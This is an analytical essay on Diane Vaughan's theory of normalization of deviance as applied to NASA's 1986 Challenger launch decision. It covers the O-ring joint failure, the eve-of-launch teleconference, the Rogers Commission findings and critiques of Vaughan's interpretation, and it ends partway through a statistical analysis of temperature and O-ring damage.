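# Diane Vaughan's Normalization of Deviance and The Challenger Launch Decision

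## 1986: the Challenger accident and the official explanation

Normalization of deviance is the American sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a group gradually comes to accept departures from what it expected, one decision at a time. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used it to explain why the US space agency NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the seals in its booster rockets. She argued that managers and engineers had together come to accept growing damage to the seals over several years, within NASA's own rules, and that managers did not knowingly gamble with safety. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), an article that retraces the research, attributes the accident to "mistake, not misconduct".

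Vaughan contradicted the official investigation by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Attorney General William Rogers. The commission reported in June 1986, and its account became the accepted one.

### The booster joint and how it failed

At launch, a shuttle consisted of the winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank. Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, built the booster motors in steel segments. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the work. Crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked the segments and launched the shuttle.

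The segments were connected at Kennedy by field joints. In each joint, the lower rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid into a slot in the upper rim of the segment below (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, sat in grooves around the joint, and putty filled the space on the inner side, toward the burning fuel. The joints had putty from the first flights, but the brand changed in 1983 after the original maker stopped producing it.

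When the motor lit, gas pressure was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it and forcing the first, or primary, O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed to seal, the secondary ring behind it was to do the same job. All this had to happen within a fraction of a second, because the same pressure also bent the joint apart, and a ring that moved late might never close the gap. The Commission estimated that the gap at the primary ring widened by up to 0.029 inches and stopped widening about 0.6 seconds after ignition.

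Thiokol's designers had expected pressure to tighten the joint, but a 1977 test showed that pressure loosened it, an effect engineers called joint rotation. By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that rotation could leave the secondary ring useless, and they moved the joint to Criticality 1, NASA's category for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. According to the Commission, many of these managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

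When crews took apart the boosters after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had touched the O-rings, which nobody at Thiokol or NASA had expected. They came to distinguish erosion, in which hot gas eats into a ring, from blow-by, in which gas gets past a ring and leaves soot behind it.

At Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, the air temperature was 36°F, 15 degrees lower than at any earlier launch. The Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed was at about 28°F. Cold rubber recovers its shape slowly, and a squeezed O-ring is five times as responsive at 75°F as at 30°F. The gap in the failed joint also averaged only about 0.004 inches, which pressed the ring against all three walls of its groove and left the gas no room to get behind it and push.

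Cameras recorded the first puff of smoke from the lowest field joint of the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. The puffs stopped within about two seconds. Either a small leak continued out of sight, or combustion debris plugged the hole until wind and steering loads broke the plug. At about 58 seconds, a flame appeared at the same spot. The escaping gas breached the external tank, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds into the flight. All seven crew members died, including a schoolteacher whose place on the flight had drawn a large television audience.

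The Commission blamed a design that was "unacceptably sensitive" to several factors, including temperature, the dimensions of the parts, their materials, their reuse and the loads of launch.

### Flight Readiness Review

Before each launch, NASA ran a Flight Readiness Review, in which engineers' and managers' assessments of risk passed upward through four levels, from Level IV to Level I.

| Level | Who certified what | For Challenger's boosters |
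|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready | Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed on 9 January |
| III | NASA project managers at the centers reviewed the contractors' case; at Marshall the center director heard it too | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager at Marshall, who reported to Stanley Reinartz |
| II | The shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston took certification from every part of the program | Arnold Aldrich |
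| I | The head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired a final conference about two weeks before launch, with the chief engineer and the center directors | Jesse Moore, on 15 January |

A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch. It met the day before to close open items and hear about new problems, and senior officials routinely encouraged people to report late concerns. The Commission acknowledged that everyone followed the procedure for Challenger, but it criticized the information that the reviews passed on. Investigators found no mention of the O-rings in several inches of paper from the whole chain of reviews.

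### The teleconference of 27 January

High crosswinds on 27 January forced NASA to postpone the launch by a day. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit and about 26°F at the new launch time. In Utah, the Thiokol engineer Robert Ebeling worried that this was far below any temperature they had data for, and he called his colleagues together. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, asked a Marshall official there to arrange a telephone conference. He also wanted Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, involved so that the outcome would be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

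The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Thiokol's plant, Marshall and Kennedy. According to the Commission's reconstruction from testimony, Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, presented much of the case. After the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, with the O-rings at 53°F, he had seen jet-black grease between the rings, in one joint over an arc of 110 degrees. He said a colder ring would be harder and would seal later, and compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight's was much worse. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

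Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation, which was not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

Marshall's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the engineers' data did not change the existing grounds for flying. His question "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" became notorious, though he told the Commission that it was quoted out of context. He said that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

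Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's people took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, and each stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. When Rogers asked why he had changed his mind, Lund said that Marshall had always required Thiokol to show that its motor was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready" instead, and they could not.

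At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Thiokol's managers now held that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. After the call, McDonald, who was at Kennedy, kept arguing in person and told the NASA managers he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

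The Commission considered the failure to pass on Thiokol's objections as important as Thiokol's reversal. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich, at Level II, around 11:30 p.m. to discuss the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the two organizations had resolved it, but Lucas was not in the chain that approved launches. Mulloy argued that this was a Level III problem, that Level III had dealt with it, and that no launch rule was involved. Aldrich and Moore testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the director of Kennedy and the launch director, who said he would not have launched if he had known. The Commission also noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference with Thiokol.

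The Commission also thought that a careful look at NASA's own records would have supported Boisjoly. The people on the call had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which were scattered across the range from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the records showed O-ring damage in the field joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

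### The amoral calculator explanation

An amoral calculator is a decision-maker who knowingly breaks rules or risks harm because they expect to gain more than they lose. Proving that Marshall's managers fit this description would require showing that they knew of the danger, had a reason to accept it, and got around the rules meant to prevent it. The Commission never used the phrase "amoral calculator", but its evidence appeared to establish all three points.

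In the official explanation, NASA's motive for launching was to keep to its schedule. The agency had promised Congress and its customers a shuttle that would make space flight "routine and economical", and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, with strain, and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Commission described shrinking training time for crews, shortages of spare parts, and contract staff at Kennedy who worked 72 hours a week or more. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

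The Commission published written warnings spanning nine years. Marshall engineers had objected to the joint in memos from 1977 onward, one of which called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Boisjoly wrote to Lund in July 1985 that a failure in a field joint could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. Ebeling opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" On this evidence, no manager close to the boosters could claim to have been unaware of the problem, yet the flights continued. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette" because each safe return persuaded NASA that it could lower its standards a little further.

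NASA's handling of its own rules was also at issue. After a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint was found never to have sealed, and gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the boosters, a formal flag for an unresolved safety problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. NASA required such constraints to be reported to Level II, but Aldrich and Moore had not heard of this one. Vaughan later disputed the Commission's understanding of a waiver. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although no one had fixed it. When Rogers asked the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed, an entry Mulloy called an error.

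In this light, the silence after the teleconference looked like the latest instance of a long habit of concealment. A year earlier, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the cold-weather damage had been reduced to a single chart by the time it reached Level I, and the chart left out temperature. The Commission wrote that Marshall's managers had a "propensity" to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally instead of passing them on.

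As Vaughan summarizes the official account, NASA managers under extraordinary schedule pressure had been warned of the risk, took it knowingly, and willfully broke internal rules to launch on time. Production pressure, rule violations and a cover-up together suggested amoral calculation, and press coverage made that interpretation the conventional wisdom. The case is strong because it explains both the reversal at Thiokol and the phone call to Aldrich with one familiar motive, and because it rests on sworn testimony and documents that the managers themselves had written or received.

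The Commission's report was more guarded than the story people took from it, in which managers deliberately traded lives for punctuality. The Commission wrote that schedule considerations "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns", which is a much weaker claim. It also observed that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to have believed the O-ring risk was critical; they thought they had ample margin. That belief is hard to reconcile with a deliberate trade, because a manager who sincerely thinks a seal has enough margin may be badly wrong, but he is not weighing the crew's lives against the schedule.

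Like most readers in 1986, Vaughan did not dwell on it. She was looking for a case of misconduct in an organization not run for profit, and NASA seemed to fit. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the report made it look as if "you had amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

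## 1986 to 1992: what Vaughan found in the archive

Vaughan came to the Challenger case with a theory of organizational misconduct that she had published in 1983. In that theory, people are more likely to break laws and rules to reach their organization's goals when competition and scarcity put the organization under pressure, its structure gives them opportunities, and regulators fail to deter them. Vaughan planned a single chapter on Challenger in a book that would also cover corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence.

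Because Vaughan defined misconduct as rule-breaking, she first had to confirm that NASA's managers had broken rules. The first volume of the Commission's report listed apparent violations on the eve of the launch, on two occasions in 1985, and earlier. She checked the three most controversial against the hearing transcripts and NASA's procedural documents. In the thirteenth month of the project, she concluded that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) places the discovery in a research year at Oxford, when Vaughan was ill in a village cottage and realized she "had made a tremendous mistake".

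She abandoned the hypothesis. Outsiders had called these actions deviant after the accident, but the people who took them might have considered them normal. To find out, she had to reconstruct how they had made decisions about the boosters since 1977.

### The documents and how she read them

The project became a historical ethnography, in which a researcher reconstructs a past group's culture and reasoning from the documents and testimony it left. The Commission had demanded every NASA document on the boosters and deposited the evidence at the National Archives in Washington. Vaughan had over 122,000 pages of NASA documents there, as well as about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified before the Commission. She also used the hearing transcripts and videos, and the report of the House Committee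 on Science and Technology, which had reviewed the Commission's work. She obtained NASA's engineering risk assessments for all shuttle launches under the Freedom of Information Act.

In earlier research Vaughan had coded interviews by topic and tracked the patterns on index cards. She tried this again for a month but gave up because it would have taken a year or more and separated each statement from the account it belonged to. The investigators had asked people to tell the history of the boosters in chronological order, and she needed that order to see what each person knew when they judged a risk. So she went through the decisions one at a time. For each, she identified who took part, often from signatures on review documents, and compared what they later told investigators with what they had written at the time.

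Vaughan did not interview the five key NASA managers until 1992. Davies reports that she expected hindsight to distort people's accounts of such a public event, so she wanted to work out what had happened from the documents first. Her initial interviews with these managers lasted four to eight hours each. She regularly telephoned Boisjoly and Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who had worked on the joint since the 1970s, for help with the technology. Both men had also taken part in the events she was writing about.

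### The disputed rules and memos

Vaughan's main example of a misunderstood rule is Mulloy's repeated waiving of the 1985 launch constraint. In the hearings, Commission members kept asking why he would "waive" a constraint, and she thought they took the word to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a documented exception to a rule. Engineers reviewed the problem again before the flight, and managers signed a waiver if the analysis justified it. The constraint required this extra review but did not ground the shuttle.

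Mulloy's testimony fits this reading. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged him to check whether recent flights had changed the grounds for flying. Other evidence in *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Rogers Commission's chapter on the joint, fits less well. Marshall had not made the required report to Level II, and the Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing papers for the flight reviews. Challenger flew without a recorded waiver because the mistaken entry had closed the problem. Vaughan (1997) maintained in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that managers had followed every launch decision rule, which can be true only if reporting requirements are not counted among those rules.

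Under Marshall's own definition, given in a 1980 letter, any open problem on a Criticality 1 part was a constraint until someone resolved it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. In March 1984 Marshall recorded that erosion in the field joints might recur but was not a constraint. The definition and this record are consistent only if a leak counted as a "problem" and erosion alone did not.

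Feynman, who accused NASA of playing Russian roulette, had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" and "acceptable erosion" in the booster charts. Vaughan next found "acceptable risk" in the charts for other shuttle parts too, and then found the explanation in a NASA safety document that J. B. Hammack and M. L. Raines wrote in March 1981, a month before the first shuttle flight. "The Acceptable Risk Process" acknowledged that such an experimental vehicle would still carry some risk after engineers had done everything they could. Before each launch, engineers therefore had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. To insiders, the phrase meant that they had completed a required step.

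Vaughan also reread the engineers' warnings. According to her, the Commission reported that Ray had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. In the original, Ray called "no change" unacceptable and listed ways to make the design acceptable. He later joined a team that carried out such changes. Her complaint is overstated, since the Commission's chapter on the joint quotes the phrase correctly, and rejecting "no change" still meant rejecting the existing design. By 1980 NASA had adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims, but Ray had called a redesigned tang the best long-term fix. Vaughan's stronger point is that Ray came to agree that the boosters were an acceptable risk, even though he was still disputing Thiokol's measurements of joint rotation in 1984.

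Boisjoly's warning of "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo is harder for Vaughan to explain. She argues that managers would have read the word as a formal category. NASA ranked every shuttle part by what would happen if it failed, and over 700 parts were in the same category as the booster joint. People expressed real worry with euphemisms such as "a bad day". Lund's response gives her some support. Three weeks after the memo, he announced a task force on the seals and wrote that a leak would be "catastrophic", yet the flights continued. But Boisjoly had also written of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and had called the policy of flying without fear of failure mistaken, and neither statement could be read as a category label. Vaughan's reading may explain why the memo did not alarm its recipients, but it does not explain what Boisjoly meant.

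### How the Commission went wrong

After watching the hearings on video, Vaughan believed the Commission's members had tried hard to find the truth. But President Reagan had given them three months, so they relied on investigators to conduct interviews, read the files and brief them on what mattered. The briefings left out much of the context. Members also searched the document database by keyword or name, so they could find Ray's memo without seeing his later work on the joint.

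The investigators knew the launch had ended in disaster, so they looked for witnesses who could explain bad decisions, which narrowed the evidence further. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Vaughan had repeated these errors herself by treating the first volume of the Commission's report as primary evidence.

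### The O-ring record

Once Vaughan had put the booster decisions in order, she saw that the same sequence kept repeating. The book lists five steps:

1. A signal of potential danger
2. An official act acknowledging escalated risk
3. A review of the evidence
4. An official act accepting the risk
5. A shuttle launch

If the flight went well, the damage that reviewers had just accepted became a precedent for the next decision.

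The normalization of deviance began before there was any damage to the joint. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes how all four levels of review certified the boosters as an acceptable risk in March 1981. This allowed flights to proceed and meant engineers would respond to problems by fixing the joint instead of redesigning it.

Four flights show how the limits changed. The measurements come from the Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* and its chapter on the joint.

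| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Engineers' reasons for flying again | What reviewers newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Field joint: 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | Gas had come through holes in the putty | Nothing formally; reviews for the next flight did not cover it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Field joint: 0.040 inches on a primary ring. Nozzle joint: 0.039 inches | Calculations gave a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test | Primary-ring erosion within the calculated maximum |
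| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Two field joints: 0.038 and 0.010 inches on primary rings, with blow-by; heat reached one secondary ring | Erosion was within past experience, exposure to gas was brief, and the secondary ring was a backup | Blow-by past a primary ring in a field joint |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle joint: 0.171 inches on a primary ring that never sealed, and 0.032 inches on the secondary | A leak check before launch had missed the faulty seal, and a higher test pressure would catch it | Erosion of a secondary ring |

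The 1984 episode follows the five steps closely. Thiokol filed a problem report on the damage, its engineers analyzed the erosion, and in late March the Level I review agreed to fly despite the possibility of further erosion. The next shuttle flew on 6 April. In testing, a ring could lose only about 5 percent more than the calculated maximum and still seal, though later tests with hot gas raised that depth to 0.125 inches. NASA headquarters also ordered a formal review of the seals but did not delay the next flight for it. Thiokol presented its final answer 16 months later.

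The five steps describe STS-2, the first episode in the series, less well than the later ones. The erosion was the deepest in any field joint before Challenger, yet Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and the review papers for STS-3 do not mention it. Vaughan regards this first acceptance as the critical one. A manager told her that after accepting a first anomaly, "You can't go back." But the review papers do not give a maximum for erosion until March 1984.

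After 51-C, Thiokol told reviewers for the first time that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was acceptable. Vaughan calls the cold a weak signal, since the shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights at about 20°F and engineers thought such a spell unlikely to recur. She also writes that they had no evidence that cold had caused the damage. That is fair for February 1985 but less so for the summer, by which time Thiokol had tested how well the O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as a gap opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. Thiokol sent Marshall these results in August, then left temperature out of a September presentation on the seals.

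On 51-B, erosion reached nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why this had not made him doubt the calculations for the field joints too. He answered that the 0.090-inch maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and the ring on 51-B had never sealed. The leak check at 100 pounds per square inch had been too weak to reveal the fault because putty could hold that pressure. The field joints were already checked at 200 pounds.

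The higher air pressure in the stronger check blew holes in the putty, and hot gas then reached the O-rings through them. The Rogers Commission found that as the test pressure for the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew that the check could cause erosion, but accepted this to make sure the rings were in position. Vaughan therefore calls the erosion of 1985 a routine signal. Engineers had predicted it, so each new case reassured them that they understood the joint.

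The wording of the reviews changed along with the limits. Erosion was described as "acceptable" in March 1984, "allowable" that September and "within experience base" by the autumn of 1985. In November 1985 a shuttle returned with erosion in both nozzle joints and blow-by in one. The Level I review in December recorded no anomalies from that flight.

### The production of culture

Vaughan used this record to develop the first part of her explanation, the production of culture. In her account, repeated decisions in a work group created a shared belief that the seal damage was an acceptable risk. Engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol compared each new case of damage mainly with what they had accepted before, and seldom with the original design, which allowed for none. Each step was small, had a technical argument behind it, and was followed by a safe flight. The group never had to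 decide at a single meeting to accept everything it was accepting by the end of 1985.

The belief depended heavily on the secondary O-ring. In its February 1985 briefings, two years after NASA officially stopped counting the ring as a backup, Thiokol still called it redundant, based on the actual dimensions of the parts. In August, Thiokol estimated that the ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance after that.

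Vaughan's best evidence that engineers also considered the risk acceptable is that the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the earlier risk assessments and repeatedly recommended flying. This is hard to reconcile with the view that managers overruled their engineers for years. The Commission had already written that NASA and Thiokol responded to damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable, and it blamed them for failing to respond to warnings. Vaughan added an account of how competent people could see the same damage and sincerely conclude that they had responded.

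People can follow a procedure and still judge badly, though, and Feynman criticized more than the words in the charts. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three, because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that was designed not to crack but has cracked a third of the way through. The design has failed, and there is no safety factor. He also examined the model that engineers used to predict erosion, in which depth varied as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. They had obtained this exponent by fitting a line to data on a similar material, and some data points were twice as high as the line. An error of that size would be much larger than the difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inches.

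Vaughan replied that no one was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. This is a persuasive explanation of their confidence but does not justify their judgment, since Feynman thought safe flights were worthless as evidence unless engineers understood the cause of the damage. He had also found standards slipping in a similar way for the shuttle's main engines, where NASA came to tolerate cracked turbine blades. That agrees with Vaughan's discovery that accepting known flaws was routine across the program, but it makes the routine look more dangerous. The two are closer on motive than the Russian roulette comparison suggests, since Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves", which describes a mistake better than a gamble.

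It is harder to establish what people believed before the accident. By the time they testified, they were grieving and facing blame, and they had good reason to remember having been confident. To guard against this, Vaughan mainly relied on documents from the time and checked later testimony against them. A risk assessment signed in 1984 cannot have been influenced by the accident in 1986, but it shows only what its signers were willing to certify. Ebeling told the Commission he had come to feel that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. Asked whether he had voiced this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." By late 1985, some engineers' private views differed greatly from the position they supported in formal reviews. Vaughan acknowledges their growing concern, but the production of culture alone does not explain why their recommendations stayed the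 same.

Before publication, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and Thiokol, and followed up by telephone. Many learned for the first time what had happened at the other two sites during the teleconference. She reports that their corrections were mostly minor and factual, and that only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. Agreement from managers whom the book cleared of misconduct is weak evidence about their motives, but it is better evidence that she had the procedures and the sequence of events right, especially as her readers included people who had been on opposite sides in the teleconference.

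## 1996: why the pattern continued and how it shaped the launch decision

By late 1985 several booster engineers were worried about the seals, yet the work group kept recommending launches. Vaughan did not think the group's belief in acceptable risk could have lasted so long on its own, so she added two causes from outside the group. The culture of production made it seem ordinary to trade safety against cost and time. Structural secrecy kept people elsewhere in NASA from recognizing how serious the problem was.

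### The culture of production

Congress funded NASA generously during the Apollo moon program. By the program's end, the Vietnam War was straining the federal budget and support for space exploration had weakened, so NASA's leaders promised Congress a shuttle that would largely pay for itself. It would fly often, like a bus, and customers would pay to send up satellites and experiments. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, traces the schedule pressure to this bargain, which made NASA's income depend on the number of flights. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders and President Reagan declared the shuttle operational, which officially ended the test period.

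Booster engineers and managers therefore had to meet several demands at once. They had inherited Apollo's technical culture, which required rigorous, quantitative analysis. Congress and the White House expected them to control costs and keep to the schedule. They also faced far more paperwork than before, because NASA was giving more work to contractors and the Reagan administration was tightening its control of federal agencies.

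Vaughan argues that together these demands kept the shuttle flying. The engineers' calculations showed a margin of safety, so by their own standards they had no case for stopping. Finding out why the joint behaved as it did would have required long tests, which the schedule discouraged. Completing every procedure also reassured them that they had done all they could.

The engineers' training had prepared them to compromise. Engineers usually work for companies or agencies with limited budgets, where they learn to accept a design that is good enough and to expect conflict between cost and safety. Most of NASA's managers had the same background. One told Vaughan, "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike."

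In 1992 a manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. "That didn't have serious economic consequences." The project's chief engineer recalled that a redesign would have taken money and time, so someone would first have had to show that the joint was unsafe. He said nobody was claiming that it was.

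The parachute remark could also support the official explanation, since the manager openly ranked problems by cost. Vaughan's interpretation requires that he sincerely believed erosion was harmless. NASA's record of delays gives her some support. The agency had already postponed Challenger three times and the previous shuttle seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once obtained a two-month delay. NASA would delay a launch for a problem it recognized, but the culture of production made it hard to see erosion as a problem.

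### Structural secrecy

The Rogers Commission suspected Marshall's managers of keeping the O-ring problem to themselves. Vaughan argues instead that people throughout the review system knew about the damage but failed to grasp its meaning. She uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how an organization's structure limits what people learn and shapes how they interpret it, without anyone hiding anything.

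The engineers received the evidence in a misleading order. At first they saw what Vaughan calls mixed signals, in which a flight returned with damage, engineers found a cause and corrected it, and the next few flights returned undamaged. Vaughan notes that a piece of lint on a ring was enough to cause damage, so a local explanation was usually available. The cold-weather damage in January 1985 came later and was a weak signal. The frequent erosion that followed was a routine signal.

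Some signals never reached people higher up. At the lowest level of Flight Readiness Review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation was down to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data and doubts. Senior officials could question what the engineers presented, but they had no analysis of their own to compare it with. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that project managers had already accepted.

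NASA's safety regulators had the same weakness. The external panels were independent, but they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious. They were therefore least likely to catch the error that mattered most here, which was engineers underestimating how serious a problem was.

This account convincingly explains how doubts disappeared on the way up, but it is less convincing as an explanation of everything that went unreported. The need to keep summaries short does not explain why Marshall failed to report a launch constraint that its rules required it to report. Not everyone knew about the damage, either. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book by a writer on management ethics, cites testimony that the astronauts were unaware of any concern about the O-rings. Officials also chose to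 cut safety staff, even if they did not foresee the result, and Allinson quotes Vaughan's own statement that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system".

Vaughan argues that none of her three causes was enough on its own. The production of culture explains how the group came to accept more and more damage, the culture of production explains why the group kept going, and structural secrecy explains why nobody outside stepped in. One case is not enough to test this properly, because all three causes were present for years and no one can remove one to see what would have happened. Her best evidence that they acted together came late in the research, when she assembled the accounts of all 34 participants in the teleconference and found that the same causes had operated in a single evening.

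### The teleconference as Vaughan reconstructs it

The three sites had no video link. The cold was a record, NASA had never before made a launch decision by teleconference, and engineers had never made a no-launch recommendation on the eve of a flight.

Vaughan finds that schedule pressure affected how Thiokol's engineers prepared for the call. They set themselves a deadline of 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, because the ground crew would start fueling the external tank at 12:30 a.m. and draining it was slow and expensive. They divided the charts among themselves and faxed each one as they finished it. Nobody reviewed the whole set, and some of the people who wrote the recommendation had not seen the data charts.

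The resulting presentation was weak. Thiokol proposed a limit of 53°F, but its charts included data suggesting that the rings would seal at 30°F and showed trouble on a flight at 75°F. Engineers had earlier used some of the same charts to argue for flying. According to Vaughan, all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers.

Marshall's managers demanded quantitative evidence, as they would have in any review. They would have to defend a cancellation to their superiors, and they expected the 53°F limit to apply to every later launch. Vaughan thinks their anger, which intimidated the engineers, reflected schedule pressure. But she thinks the greater error was to apply the usual standard at all. Requiring numbers from people who want to stop a launch endangers the crew, even though the same requirement protects the crew when it is applied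 to people who want to launch. She argues that the engineers' unquantified concern should have been enough to stop the launch.

During Thiokol's private discussion, an administrator who knew little about the technology took charge and repeated Marshall's objections. The engineers had no new data to answer them with. Jerald Mason's instruction to Robert Lund to put on his "management hat" sounds like an order to put business first. It also fits one of the customs that Vaughan says everyone followed that night, about the roles of managers and engineers when engineers disagreed. Both readings can be true, since a custom that lets managers settle a technical dispute also lets them settle it for business reasons.

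Meanwhile, people at the other two sites expected a cancellation. The top decision-maker at Marshall was making a list of people to call to stop the launch. Thiokol's engineers did not know this. They stayed silent after the discussion, so people at the other sites did not know the engineers still objected.

Others with useful information had been silent throughout, some because they deferred to rank and some because they felt they had been away from booster work for too long. Vaughan reports that only one Thiokol engineer feared a catastrophe, and that this engineer did not speak during the call because of NASA's norms about who could. The rest, she reports, expected more damage but not a disaster. This is hard to reconcile with a memo Roger Boisjoly wrote six months earlier, in which he said he feared losing a flight.

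Vaughan concludes that conformity caused the disaster. The joint had not performed as its designers expected, but the people judging it were following their workplace's norms. She calls the outcome a mistake because they were trying to make a safe decision with rules that did not suit the situation.

The list of people to call is strong evidence against the idea that Marshall was determined to launch regardless of what Thiokol said. Vaughan also points out that managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. This was still below Thiokol's limit, but waiting would have reduced the risk without losing a day. Their not waiting suggests that they did not think the cold was dangerous. She also rejects a rumor that NASA was hurrying so that Reagan could speak to the crew during his State of the Union address, because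 NASA allowed no outside calls to a crew in its first 48 hours in orbit.

### Were the data too weak?

Many of the engineers said afterwards that they had lacked the data to convince NASA, and Columbia Magazine repeated this explanation in its fortieth-anniversary article. Vaughan had disagreed in 1998, writing that hindsight showed "they did have the data". Two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, had charted all the launches by temperature and found a clear relationship between cold and damage. She believed such a chart would have stopped the launch.

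The argument that night was largely about two flights. Three field-joint O-rings had shown heat damage or erosion on 51-C, at 53°F, and two had on 61-A, at 75°F. The other five flights with damage were at temperatures in between and had one affected ring each, so damage plotted against temperature formed a rough U, and temperature seemed to make no difference. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout, asks whether people would have drawn the right conclusion if 61-A had had one damaged ring instead of two. Counting rings also hid Boisjoly's main point, that the soot looked much worse on the colder flight.

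Cherry reprints this plot from *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, next to a second plot that includes the flights without damage. Those flights were essential, because no one can tell whether damage is more common in the cold without knowing how many warm flights had none. People had left them out because they thought undamaged flights could reveal nothing about the cause of damage.

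Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated the risk from the 23 earlier launches with usable data. They used logistic regression, which models how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. If *p* is the probability of damage and *T* is the temperature, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

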